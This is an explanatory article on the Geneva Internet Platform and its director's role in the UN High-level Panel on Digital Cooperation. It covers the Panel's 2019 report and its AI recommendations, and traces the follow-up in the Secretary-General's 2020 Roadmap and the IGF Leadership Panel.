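# The Geneva Internet Platform and the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

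## The Geneva Internet Platform and its part in running the Panel

In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise on how governments, companies, civil society and engineers should work together on digital technology. The Panel delivered its report in June 2019, and Guterres responded a year later with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is a Swiss-backed centre in Geneva for discussion, training and information on digital policy. Its main connection to the Panel was its head, Jovan Kurbalija, who spent about a year away from the Platform as one of two executive directors of the Panel's secretariat, the small staff that organised the Panel's work.

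### The Platform, Diplo and Digital Watch

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) initiated the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) in 2014, according to the platform's *About GIP*. It launched publicly on 8 April. *Geneva Internet Platform Launches* (Astruc, 2014) described it as a new venue for neutral engagement among people involved in governing the internet.

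In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014), Kurbalija counted more than a hundred venues that dealt with internet issues and said that even large players could not follow them all. The GIP briefs diplomats in Geneva, trains those about to take up a post there, and helps small and developing countries, some of which have no mission in the city. Kurbalija said openly that the GIP also aimed to promote Geneva as a place for negotiating internet policy.

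DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit that the governments of Malta and Switzerland established in 2002, runs the GIP. According to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, it has trained more than 7,500 people. Diplo's founding director, Kurbalija, is a former diplomat with a background in international law. In 1992, before Diplo took its present form, he set up a unit on information technology and diplomacy at an academy in Malta.

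Switzerland co-finances Diplo, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta*. Kurbalija said in 2014 that the GIP's two Swiss founders funded it with less than half a million francs a year, and that Diplo added significant support in kind. He also said that the GIP could not accept money with "strings attached". The funders do, however, sit on its steering committee, alongside the canton of Geneva. An earlier, broader committee also included the University of Geneva, the security-governance centre DCAF and the board of the Swiss federal institutes of technology, according to ITU's *Project Details*.

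The GIP launched its online observatory, Digital Watch (dig.watch), on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. At launch it covered 42 policy issues, 158 organisations, 335 treaties and other instruments, and 291 events (Internet Society, 2015). Its editors keep process pages, which follow one negotiation or institution over time, and publish reports on individual meetings. They have also mapped more than 1,000 "digital mechanisms" (the bodies, agreements and forums through which people make digital policy). A monthly newsletter has appeared since 2015 in languages including English, French and Portuguese, and the GIP holds a briefing on the last Tuesday of each month.

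Digital Watch is a detailed source on the Panel's history but not a detached one, since its operator's director was helping to run the Panel. It also contains minor errors. For example, Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* dates the New York launch of the Panel's report to 10 July 2019, while the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* dates it to 10 June.

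### The Panel's mandate and members

Guterres argued that a panel was needed because digital technology was changing faster than countries' means of cooperating on it. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), he called those means "unequal to the challenge". The terms of reference, which open the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Annexes* (2019), called for a report that would identify good practices and gaps, raise awareness among policymakers and the public, and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems of digital cooperation". Members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or companies.

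The Panel had nine months to do its work. The UN later wrote that the Panel had kept to this, which is true if the nine months began with its first meeting, in New York in late September 2018, rather than with the appointments in July. The Panel met in person twice more, in Geneva in January 2019 and in Helsinki in April, and held virtual meetings in between.

The Panel could only make recommendations, which no government or company had to follow. Its report was meant to contribute independently to public debate and help member states in their own consultations. Its terms required it to respect existing UN structures and avoid duplicating other forums. In its *Fact Sheet*, the Panel promised not to seek new structures or treaties.

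Observers disagreed about whether advice of this kind achieves much. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that such panels address decision-making bodies that might not know the panels exist, and that famous members only make them look effective. It did not compare earlier panels. A columnist for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, did, and was more hopeful. The Brundtland Commission of the 1980s had introduced the idea of sustainable development, and the Maitland Commission had been the first to address what people now call the digital divide. Neither could enforce its recommendations, but both changed the vocabulary of later negotiations. Whether the Panel did the same is a fairer test of it than whether anyone followed its recommendations.

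The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder and then executive chairman of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, co-chaired the Panel. The other members included Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and worked at Google; the economist Jean Tirole; and government ministers from Botswana, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. There were 11 women and nine men.

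The choice of members drew criticism before they had met. In APC's *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*, dated 17 September 2018, APC, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International welcomed the Panel, its gender balance and its inclusion of people who were not state representatives and so not constrained by a government's position. But they thought it had too many members from business, including multinationals with "vested interests" in the outcome, too few from civil society and too many from the global North. The published list of members largely supports these criticisms. At least six of the 20 came from companies, while only two plainly worked for campaigning organisations. Thirteen came from the global North, counting Israel, Russia and South Korea.

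The four groups also worried that the UN had deliberately left out people from the long-running debates on internet governance. They saw some justification for this, because those debates had produced no breakthrough, but feared that the people excluded would feel little duty to carry out the results. However, the UN had not left out everyone from that field. Cerf had chaired the board of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, and another member, Fadi Chehadé, had been its chief executive. Kurbalija had also worked in internet governance.

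No direct reply to the letter seems to exist. The nearest thing to one is the Panel's fact sheet, whose authors do not mention it. They wrote that the Secretary-General had invited independent experts from a broad mix of disciplines, that the group was balanced by gender, age and geographic origin, and that it included several people under 35. On the weight of business they offered no defence. One of the people whom Intellectual Property Watch (2018) interviewed that autumn conceded the point about civil society, remarking that more members from there and from the technology community would have made the Panel itself more multistakeholder. (The word describes a process in which companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part alongside governments.)

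The critics got some of what they wanted on procedure. The Panel opened a public call for contributions in October 2018, as they had asked. They had also asked to see drafts of the report, but the secretariat refused to share a full text. APC was still fairly content with the process, and in its *Response to the report of the UN Secretary General's High Level Panel* (2019) it thanked the Panel for its openness to input.

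### Kurbalija and the secretariat

Kurbalija shared the post of executive director with Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who later became the Secretary-General's Technology Envoy. The UN listed both as ex officio, meaning they were on the Panel's roll because of their post and did not count among its 20 members.

Kurbalija had spent much of his career in UN discussions of the internet. According to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, he was a member of the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005. From 2006 to 2010 he advised the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN-convened meeting that discusses internet policy but does not decide it. He then sat on a committee for NETmundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in São Paulo. His textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, is available in nine languages.

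ITIF's *Jovan Kurbalija*, a profile by an American technology-policy think tank, records that he took leave from both Diplo and the GIP to work for the Panel. Stephanie Borg Psaila, a Maltese lawyer and former journalist, replaced him at the head of both. Digital Watch's *Stephanie Borg Psaila* describes Kurbalija's UN job as a one-year position, and she was still interim director on 25 June 2019, when she led the GIP's monthly briefing. During those months, Kurbalija therefore worked for the Panel as head of its secretariat, while Borg Psaila directed the GIP's work. Because he had taken leave rather than resigned, he had a post to return to, and he later did return.

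The secretariat worked from New York and Geneva. Its staff list has 13 names, including three interns and an adviser on loan from the IGF secretariat until October 2018. Five of the job titles concern engagement, research or communications. The staff of such a panel arrange meetings, run the consultation, brief the members and turn their discussions into text the members can accept. The co-chairs also had their own helpers, two for Gates and four for Ma.

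That kind of work leaves room for influence, because whoever condenses many submissions for 20 busy people helps decide which points reach them. It is unclear how much of that influence Kurbalija had or used. The staff list names Andrew Wright as "Writer", but the Panel's annexes do not connect Wright, Kurbalija, Gill or any member with a particular passage or recommendation. Claire Messina, the deputy executive director, described the report as the product of the Panel's independent members. A secretariat would normally describe it that way, and her description does not establish who wrote the first drafts.

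Kurbalija's public activity is easier to trace, and it was that of an organiser and spokesman. He set out the consultation plans to the press in October 2018. The transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *How Do We Strengthen Digital Cooperation?* (2018) shows that he opened the Panel's session at the forum in Paris that November, with two members beside him.

### The consultation, and what the Platform and Diplo contributed

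The consultation ran in two phases. In autumn 2018 the Panel and its staff collected concerns and ideas, which they used to decide the scope of the work. In spring 2019 they tried out draft recommendations on the people those recommendations would affect, a step they called "road-testing".

By their own count, they carried out 125 activities. They took part in 44 policy events, held 28 briefings, 22 virtual meetings with experts, 10 workshops and 10 public town halls, and made 11 visits to capitals and technology centres. The call for contributions brought in 167 written submissions by January 2019. In all, the Panel reported contact with more than 4,000 people from 104 states, 80 international organisations, 203 companies, 125 civil society organisations and many universities, think tanks and technical bodies.

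These totals measure reach, and may count someone who attended one briefing the same as someone who debated a draft. The Panel's analysis of about 1,200 "core participants" is more informative. Of these, 40% were women and only 3% were under 30. North America accounted for 20% and Europe for 19%, compared with 13% for sub-Saharan Africa and 14% for South, Central, Southeast and East Asia combined. Half of the core participants without a global remit came from North America and Europe. The Panel admitted that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices". It said its figures compared well with those of many similar exercises in the technology sector, but did not provide figures for any of them.

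The Panel listed Diplo and the GIP separately among the roughly 70 partners it thanked for helping with this outreach. The others range from the World Bank to Verizon and include APC and Access Now, two signatories of the critical letter. The list does not show how much each partner helped.

On 25 January 2019, days after the Panel met in Geneva, the GIP hosted a debriefing on the meeting and on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a parallel body that was drafting norms of conduct for cyberspace. Marina Kaljurand chaired the commission and was also a member of the Panel. The idea for the event came from Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor, not from the GIP. Messina spoke for the Panel, and Digital Watch's *De-briefing on UN Digital Cooperation Panel and Global Commission* (2019) does not mention Kurbalija.

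Messina told the audience that Guterres wanted a frank and bold analysis, and that the members had agreed that cooperation should be multistakeholder and build on existing mechanisms. She said the report was "not a negotiated document", so outsiders would not see a complete draft. Guterres would decide on the follow-up, and the Panel was already looking for "implementation champions" to take up individual recommendations. The event let outsiders learn how the Panel was thinking at the halfway point and question its staff. The GIP provided the room and the written account, and there is no sign that it put forward positions of its own.

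The other contribution was to a regional dialogue in Africa, meant to gather views on the recommendations. Diplo was one of seven organisations that worked with the Panel on the dialogue, including the African Union Commission, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the International Telecommunication Union. The Digital Watch page does not separate Diplo's share of the work from that of the other six. Diplo regularly trains officials from developing countries, so it would have been an obvious partner even if its director had not been in the secretariat.

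### Switzerland on both sides

Switzerland founded and funds the GIP, co-founded and co-finances Diplo, and was among the Panel's donors. One of the Panel's 20 members, Doris Leuthard, was a former president of Switzerland. When Guterres appointed her, she still headed the federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, which includes OFCOM. A minister responsible for one of the GIP's two founding offices therefore joined a panel that the GIP's head was helping to run. Switzerland also stood to gain, since it had set up the GIP partly to strengthen Geneva's place in digital policy.

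None of this means that Switzerland controlled the Panel. The Panel had 13 donors, including eight governments: China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Five of these governments had a citizen on the Panel, and the Norwegian and Emirati members were ministers throughout. If it is a problem for a donor to have a citizen on the Panel, the problem lay in how the Panel was funded and was not particular to Switzerland. Kurbalija also shared his post with Gill, who had no comparable Swiss tie.

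The third link, through the secretariat, does set Switzerland apart. It was the only donor government that had for years funded the institution that one of the two executive directors had left and would return to. That is a reason to look closely at anything in the Panel's work that favoured Geneva or resembled what Diplo already did, but it is not evidence that Kurbalija or Leuthard steered the Panel that way. To judge whether they did, one would want to know how much each donor gave and how the UN chose the two executive directors, but the Panel's annexes give neither.

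## The 2019 report, "The Age of Digital Interdependence"

The Panel presented its report to Guterres on Monday 10 June 2019. He spoke about it the same day at an informal meeting of the General Assembly, where he told governments that the UN itself was "unprepared and needs to catch up", according to UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report*. The co-chairs joined him in a webcast, where they differed in emphasis. Ma attributed most fears about the internet to developed economies that wanted to "hold on to yesterday". Gates thought that worries about weak governance were legitimate and that the industry's efforts to govern itself needed to be accompanied by smart regulation.

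The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) contains 11 recommendations in five sets:

- Set 1 is about inclusion. By 2030 every adult should have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services. The Panel also wanted a platform for sharing digital public goods (such as open software and data), policies to include women and marginalised groups, and agreed measures of progress.
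- Set 2 is a single recommendation, for digital help desks.
- Set 3 is about human rights. It calls for a UN review of how existing human rights agreements apply to new technology, for social media companies to respond to human rights concerns, and for limits on how people use AI.
- Set 4 proposes a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security, which would strengthen norms for the responsible use of technology.
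- Set 5 is about the machinery of cooperation itself. It asks the Secretary-General to consult on new arrangements, and mentions that he might appoint a technology envoy.

The members did not all agree with every recommendation.

### What the Panel asked for on AI

Recommendation 3C, a single paragraph, contains four demands about "autonomous intelligent systems", meaning AI that makes decisions or acts with some independence.

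The Panel recommended designing these systems so that their decisions can be explained. It did not specify who is owed an explanation or how detailed it must be, though an engineer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from a person who has been refused a loan. It is hard to appeal a decision without an explanation, and in discussing the recommendation, the Panel added that people should have a meaningful chance to appeal when a system's decision affects their rights or opportunities.

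The Panel also said that humans should be accountable for how they use the systems. It reasoned that the law assumes someone can trace a decision to a person, and that people might evade responsibility for a system they had designed, trained or deployed. It did not decide whether liability should fall on the developers, on whoever chose the training data or on whoever put the system to use in a particular situation.

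The Panel recommended that audits and certification schemes check whether AI systems meet engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other stakeholders would develop together. This is the closest the Panel came to proposing a means of enforcement, but the recommendation does not specify an auditor or a penalty for systems that fail.

The last demand is that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." The Panel was thinking mainly of weapons, and it supported Guterres's call for a ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement. Read literally, though, the sentence would also cover software that ranks patients for emergency care.

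Besides liability and autonomous weapons, the Panel discussed manipulation and bias. It was concerned about algorithms that steer people's choices, for example to keep them looking at a screen. It also warned that systems can reproduce their makers' prejudices or the gaps in their training data, with serious results when organisations use them to decide who gets a home loan or health care. Its discussion of AI focuses on how people and institutions use the technology and does not consider whether people might lose control of a very capable system. Any later UN interest in that question would have to come from elsewhere.

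### The help desks

In recommendation 2, the Panel proposed regional and global help desks for governments, civil society and the private sector. These would help people understand digital issues and "develop capacity to steer cooperation" on the social and economic effects of technology. The Panel reasoned that many countries had to make important choices about infrastructure, training and regulation without enough expertise.

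The Panel explained most clearly how this might work in its plans for a larger Internet Governance Forum, set out in *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*. A central office would receive requests, for instance from a government drafting a law or dealing with a crisis, and pass each one to an organisation able to answer it, such as one of the help desks. The office would also coordinate training that others provided, so it would not need to employ an expert on every subject.

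Kurbalija presented the report soon after publication, on 19 June, at EuroDIG, an annual European meeting on internet governance, held in The Hague. According to Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019), he considered the help desk the "lowest hanging fruit" for follow-up. He was right in one respect, because governments can set up an advice service without first agreeing on rules for technology. But advice on a draft law is seldom purely technical, so a government would want to know who employed and paid the adviser, and the recommendation names no host or source of money.

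### Six gaps and three models

Recommendation 5A concerns the way countries and others cooperate, which the Panel found wanting in six respects. It set these out in the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Challenges and gaps*:

- Digital issues ranked low on many political agendas. The G20 had only recently begun to discuss the digital economy regularly, and no Secretary-General had opened the IGF in person until 2018.
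- Technical and standard-setting bodies often left out small and developing countries, women, young people and others, or admitted them without the means to take part effectively.
- So many bodies overlapped that newcomers had no simple place to start.
- Separate institutions dealt with different sides of one issue. One might treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and a third as human rights.
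- Policymakers lacked reliable figures. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime ran from $600 billion to $6 trillion.
- Governments, companies and civil society did not trust one another enough.

The Panel then described three models that might fill these gaps, without choosing between them. In Recommendation 5A, it asked the Secretary-General to begin an "agile and open consultation process" with the models as a starting point, and suggested a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation to mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

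**IGF Plus** would add to the existing Internet Governance Forum, whose critics complained that its discussions produced no results and that too few governments and companies took part. It would have four parts. An Advisory Group would prepare the annual meeting and choose a few policy issues to focus on each year. A Cooperation Accelerator would bring together organisations already working on the same issue. A Policy Incubator would look into reported gaps in regulation. If existing rules could not fill a gap, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal, then pass the draft to governments or other bodies with the power to adopt it. An Observatory and Help Desk would route requests for help, monitor trends and provide data on digital policy. A trust fund, open to contributions from governments, companies and others, would help pay for the expanded forum.

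**Distributed co-governance** is modeled on the bodies that run the internet's technical side, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where volunteers write standards that others adopt because they are useful. Anyone concerned with an issue could form a "digital cooperation network" to write norms for it. Support platforms would host these networks, and a loose "network of networks" would coordinate them. The networks could not enforce their norms, which governments could turn into law or ignore. The Panel thought that separating the design of norms from their enforcement would make the work faster.

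**The digital commons architecture** is modelled on how countries manage shared domains such as space and the sea. Discussions would be split into tracks, each led by a UN agency, a group of companies or universities, or a multistakeholder forum. Participants would compare cases and problems and report what they learned to an annual meeting, which could compile the lessons into guidelines. The Panel acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because private companies own much of the digital world.

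If a small developing country wanted rules for an AI system that decides which families receive a cash benefit, Recommendation 3C would give its officials an idea of what the rules should achieve, but not how to write them.

Under IGF Plus, they would send a request to the Observatory and Help Desk, which would refer them to a regional help desk or another body with experience of such laws. If no suitable rules existed anywhere, the Policy Incubator could convene benefit agencies, software companies and human rights groups to draft some, though the country's parliament would still have to pass them.

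Under distributed co-governance, the officials would look for a network already writing norms for AI in public services, and could use its text as a blueprint for their law. If no such network existed, they would have to help start one. That takes staff and time that a small ministry lacks, and engineers and companies from richer countries might do most of the writing.

In the digital commons model, the ministry would take its case to a track on AI, where it would hear how others had handled similar systems and learn from other countries' mistakes. The annual meeting might eventually issue guidelines, but nobody would have a duty to answer the ministry's particular question.

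IGF Plus offers this country the most direct help of the three models. It also depends most on a central office, which would need funding and staff. The Panel wanted to link that office to the Office of the UN Secretary-General.

### What came from the Platform and Diplo

The clearest trace of the Geneva Internet Platform in the report is a citation of Digital Watch, for the statement that more than a thousand mechanisms for digital cooperation already existed. This figure supports one of the report's main arguments, that the system had become too complicated for newcomers. Two other notes cite material from Diplo. The citations show that the report drew on the two organisations' work, but not who suggested it, and a drafter with no tie to Geneva could have found the same count online.

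The Observatory and Help Desk in IGF Plus also looks much like the GIP. Two years before the Panel existed, EuroDIG's *Diplo’s GIP Digital Watch* (2016) advertised the GIP's site as an "observatory" and a "neutral one-stop shop" for developments, explanations, events and other resources. The Panel's Observatory would likewise have followed trends and given an overview of policy, and its help desks would have offered many countries some of the help that the GIP and Diplo gave diplomats from small ones.

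The Panel's point about overlapping bodies is also much the same as Kurbalija's 2014 complaint about the number of internet venues. He had worked on this problem for years and very likely raised it with the Panel. However, no earlier proposal by him for such help desks has come to light, and no draft or minute connects him with recommendation 2.

ICT4Peace (2019), an organisation that works on the use of technology for peace, had sent the Panel its own recommendations that January. It was pleased to find several of them in the report, in particular the one on building up the skills and institutions of developing countries. This is the substance of recommendation 2, though ICT4Peace had not necessarily asked for a help desk. The Panel may have taken the idea from Kurbalija, from submissions like this one or from its own members, and very possibly from all of them.

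The IGF's small secretariat already worked in Geneva, so a larger IGF might well have brought more staff to the city. A link to the Secretary-General's office would have favored New York instead. The text of IGF Plus is not good evidence that anyone wrote it to benefit Geneva.

### The Geneva meeting and Digital Watch's coverage

The Platform's role in promoting the report is much better documented than any role it may have had in writing it. On 24 June 2019, two weeks after the New York launch, the Platform held a meeting in Geneva with other hosts including the Swiss mission to the UN, the canton, the European Union's delegation and the two Swiss federal institutes of technology. More than 80 diplomats, company representatives, academics and members of civil society attended.

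Digital Watch's *Unpacking the High-Level Panel's report* (2019) gives the programme. Gill and Kurbalija presented the recommendations, and the participants then split into five groups. Kurbalija and Anja Gengo of the IGF secretariat were the lead discussants on help desks. Gill and a Microsoft director led the group on security. Thomas Schneider of OFCOM, the Swiss communications office that had co-founded the GIP, led the discussion of the three models with the academic William Drake. AI was part of a broader session on values, human rights and emerging technologies. Kurbalija and Borg Psaila, his stand-in at the GIP, moderated the closing discussion. The GIP then launched version 2.0 of its Digital Watch observatory.

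Kurbalija's roles overlapped awkwardly. While still executive director of the Panel's secretariat, he led a discussion of help desks at an event organised by the institution from which he was on leave, on the day it relaunched a service much like the one the Panel had proposed. The overlap was not hidden, since the programme gives everyone's titles, and the meeting could not have changed the report, which was already finished. But the meeting gave the GIP an early place in the discussion of what should happen next.

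The action points suited the GIP too. Participants proposed mapping existing policy networks and mechanisms, which Digital Watch was already doing, and taking up digital inclusion before and during the IGF's meeting in Berlin that November. Digital Watch also reported that participants had stressed the Platform's neutrality and inclusivity as an asset for carrying out the recommendations. This is weak evidence of what others thought, because the Platform hosted the meeting and wrote the account. ICT4Peace, whose adviser Anne-Marie Buzatu attended, did not mention the Platform's neutrality in its summary. At the meeting, it had stressed "human security", an approach that starts from the safety of people rather than states.

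Digital Watch covered the report extensively but unevenly. Its short notice, *The Age of Digital Interdependence report published*, misnames the Panel's Declaration of Digital Interdependence as a declaration of "Digital Independence". The notice describes the proposed commitment on trust and security at some length but omits recommendation 3C, on AI. Digital Watch's *Newsletter Issue 41* (2019) treats the report mainly as one about institutions. It gives the report one of four places on the cover and lists it in the monthly summary under the architecture of internet governance. The issue's AI items include principles endorsed by the G20 and advice from a European Union expert group, but not recommendation 3C.

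The observatory's permanent page on the Panel is fuller and reproduces all the recommendations. Its editors describe their own database of mechanisms as "analogous to one of the functions of a help desk". The comparison is fair but limited, since a searchable database can direct an official to the right forum but cannot help with the wording of a law. The GIP drew the comparison itself, and at least part of the page dates from a year or more after the report, because it mentions the Roadmap of June 2020. The comparison therefore does not show what the Panel had in mind in 2019. The page also gives the wrong launch date, but this is only a slip, since Digital Watch had given the right one in the programme for the Geneva meeting.

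### Questions from outside

Business responded favourably to the report. On launch day the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed its recognition of multistakeholder dialogue in *UN High-Level on Panel Digital Cooperation recognises importance of multistakeholder dialogue* (2019). EuroDIG and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) both invited written comments. The IGF's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists replies from the British, Danish, German and Swiss governments, the Internet Society and APC, among others.

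Kurbalija faced harder questions at EuroDIG, where he answered for the Panel over two days. Digital Watch summarised the second day in part 2 of *Digital cooperation* (2019). Paul Blaker, a British government official, asked how the UN, an organisation of governments, could run processes that others found difficult to take part in. Kurbalija said that the Panel had avoided setting multilateral and multistakeholder approaches against each other. He spoke of "inclusive multilateralism", in which governments would still make the decisions that treaties require of them but would open the discussion to companies, civil society and engineers. It is unclear what would happen if governments declined to listen, and Kurbalija himself called opening these discussions a major challenge.

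Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had suggested the GIP's January debriefing, doubted that the world needed another declaration on trust and security in addition to the Paris Call, a French-led statement of principles for cyberspace, and the Tech Accord, a similar pledge by technology companies. Kurbalija saw some good in having many initiatives, but conceded that people from developing countries struggled to follow them all and could feel excluded. The Panel's answer was to "connect the dots" between existing efforts without imposing anything on them. He expected that UN member states would find it difficult to discuss even a modest supplement to the current processes. Kleinwächter's objection largely stands, because a new commitment increases the number of initiatives unless some of the older ones merge with it, and the Panel had no power to make them merge.

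Someone else asked whether the IGF might become a decision-making body. Kurbalija replied that policymaking needed to be quicker and more adaptable, but that it was unclear whether IGF Plus or another forum would provide this. He said the Panel had discussed how to fund its recommendations but had made no specific recommendation on funding, and that stakeholders were willing to support the proposed functions. He gave no cost figures. The IGF Plus trust fund would also have depended on stakeholders' willingness, because the Panel proposed only to encourage contributions.

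## The Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

Guterres launched his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on 11 June 2020, a year and a day after the Panel gave him its report. He had asked Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN under-secretary-general who was also his special adviser on the organisation's 75th anniversary, to coordinate the follow-up.

### From the report to the Roadmap

After the report came out, the UN contacted its member states and more than 300 other organisations (United Nations, 2020). Over 100 replied, and some volunteered to lead or join discussions of particular recommendations. The UN then convened eight virtual round tables, each covering one recommendation or a related pair. "Champions" led each group, and the other participants were called "key constituents". The UN picked the champions from the volunteers for their experience, diversity and earlier engagement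 with the Panel. The last criterion favoured organisations the Panel already knew.

The United Nations list of participants names DiploFoundation as one of 20 key constituents in the round table on help desks and one of 35 in the round table on the architecture of digital cooperation. These were the two subjects on which the Panel's plans had most resembled the work of Diplo and the GIP. The GIP is not listed under its own name. Diplo did not take part in the round table on AI. Switzerland joined five of the eight round tables, including those on AI and architecture but not the one on help desks.

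The round tables sent Guterres suggestions for the Roadmap, but the list does not include individual participants' proposals. Champions, which did not include Diplo, seem to have been better placed than other participants to influence the Roadmap. For example, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) led the round table on help desks, and Guterres then put the same two agencies in charge of a facility for digital training.

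### The promise of an AI advisory body

Guterres wrote that the Panel's recommendation on AI had drawn hundreds of responses, and he identified three remaining problems. Developing countries were absent from or poorly represented in most of the prominent AI forums. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together. Public authorities also needed more expertise to oversee AI and put it to good use.

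In response, Guterres said he intended to establish a multistakeholder advisory body, with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. It would advise him, governments and other organisations on trustworthy, safe AI that respected human rights. Its members could also share good practice and compare their work on standards. Such a body could include developing countries and bring together groups that had written competing principles. It would do less to address the third problem, because an advisory body does not train ministry staff. He did not set one up until 2023.

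Guterres took up only one of the Panel's four demands on AI, the one about life-and-death decisions, which matched his existing call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The other three, including audits and certification, appear only in a note that reproduces the Panel's recommendation. His own text came closest to audits in suggesting that the advisory body might exchange views on "standardization and compliance efforts". The body would have discussed checks done by others on AI systems but would not have carried out any itself. Guterres gave no reason for this, but he may have thought that the work belonged elsewhere, since he noted that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was already setting technical standards.

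Some participants in the AI round table worked on more extreme risks than those the Panel had discussed. The round table's six champions included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and its key constituents included Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and DeepMind. The dangers Guterres described were autonomous weapons, deepfakes, surveillance and discrimination. Like the Panel, he did not discuss whether people might lose control of a very capable system.

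### The help desks move inside the UN

Guterres mentioned the help desks only once in the main text, as "one potential solution" to the shortage of digital skills. He thought too much training reflected what providers had to offer rather than what countries needed. He promised a broad network of training providers, including the joint facility led by ITU and UNDP.

The network "could" also act as a clearing house, directing each request for support to someone able to provide advice or money. This was the central mechanism of the Panel's proposal, but Guterres wanted to embed it in the UN system. Resident coordinators, who head the UN's country teams, would help to assess needs and find suitable providers. His list of services covers digital strategy, needs assessments and skills training. It does not mention help with drafting a law, one of the Panel's examples, though a broad reading of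 "strategy" might include it.

Under the plan, Diplo was one of many outside providers to which the UN might refer a request. The plan did not include independent help desks, which Diplo may have argued for in the round table.

### The high-level body and the IGF Leadership Panel

Guterres wrote that there "appears to be momentum" behind IGF Plus, the Panel's plan for a stronger Internet Governance Forum, but that some people wanted to keep examining its other two models. Some governments were considering a trial of distributed co-governance at the national or regional level.

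The Secretary-General supported seven changes to the IGF, including a narrower agenda, sessions for ministers or members of parliament, and better fundraising. The name IGF Plus outlasted most of the Panel's design. The seven changes leave out three of its four parts: the Cooperation Accelerator, the Policy Incubator, and the Observatory and Help Desk.

The most disputed change was a "strategic and empowered" multistakeholder high-level body (MHLB) that would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to discussions at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and pass policy proposals to organisations with the power to adopt them. The IGF already had a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which planned its annual meeting, so the first dispute was over how the two would fit together. In the IGF's *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020), members of the advisory group set out three designs: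 a separate body of about 25 ministers and heads of organisations, a leadership team of five or six inside a reformed advisory group, or a council of about 50 that joined the two tiers.

The UN held a public consultation in February and March 2021 and received 84 contributions. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), governments, civil society and engineers were each divided. Only business came close to a common view, favouring a body inside the advisory group, the option with the most support overall.

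The fiercest opposition came from the Just Net Coalition, a network of groups critical of corporate power over the internet. Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body* reproduces its open letter to Guterres, which more than 170 groups supported, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*. The signatories objected that companies would sit as equals with governments on a body that would in practice set global digital policy. The UN summit that created the IGF had separated open discussion at the forum from policymaking, which governments were to lead. The policymaking process had never got going, and the signatories feared that the new body would take its place. They also said that the body would rely on private money and that the main proposal linked seats to funding. The working group's draft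 did not go that far. The group thought that senior members would probably have more incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat, but it ruled out making this a requirement.

Sixteen other organisations, including APC, Access Now and the Internet Society, took a milder position in APC's *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021). They argued that the IGF's main weakness was a lack of money and commitment, and asked for a cost-benefit analysis before anyone created another structure. They could accept a new body as a peer of the advisory group, but not one outside the IGF that determined how the forum worked.

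UN officials presented their own plan at an online meeting on 14 June. The Internet Governance Forum's *Briefing update on the proposed approach for implementation of the IGF Multistakeholder* (2021) records several objections:

- Participants asked why the body was apparently to be separate from the advisory group, when the consultation had favoured the opposite.
- Some feared that large companies or governments would dominate it.
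- Ministers and chief executives would have little time for it, so UN staff might end up doing the work and speaking for the forum.
- Its meetings would take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it. The advisory group's meetings were open.

The officials replied that the body was meant to support the forum and its advisory group and to bring in decision-makers. Asked about its funding, they said the money would come from the IGF's trust fund, to which governments, companies and others contributed. They did not address the request for a budget or a cost-benefit analysis. They promised to review the other points.

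Guterres went ahead with a separate body, the IGF Leadership Panel, and the IGF called for nominations in November 2021. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project and Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, wrote to ask him to reverse the decision and urged others not to nominate anyone. In *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel*, Singh (2021) claimed that an overwhelming number of responses to the consultation had opposed such a structure. The official summary supports the weaker claim that a separate body was not the favoured option. Singh posted the letter on ICANN's At-Large mailing list, where Evan Leibovitch (2021) replied that a letter rejecting the UN's proposal without offering another reform was easy to ignore.

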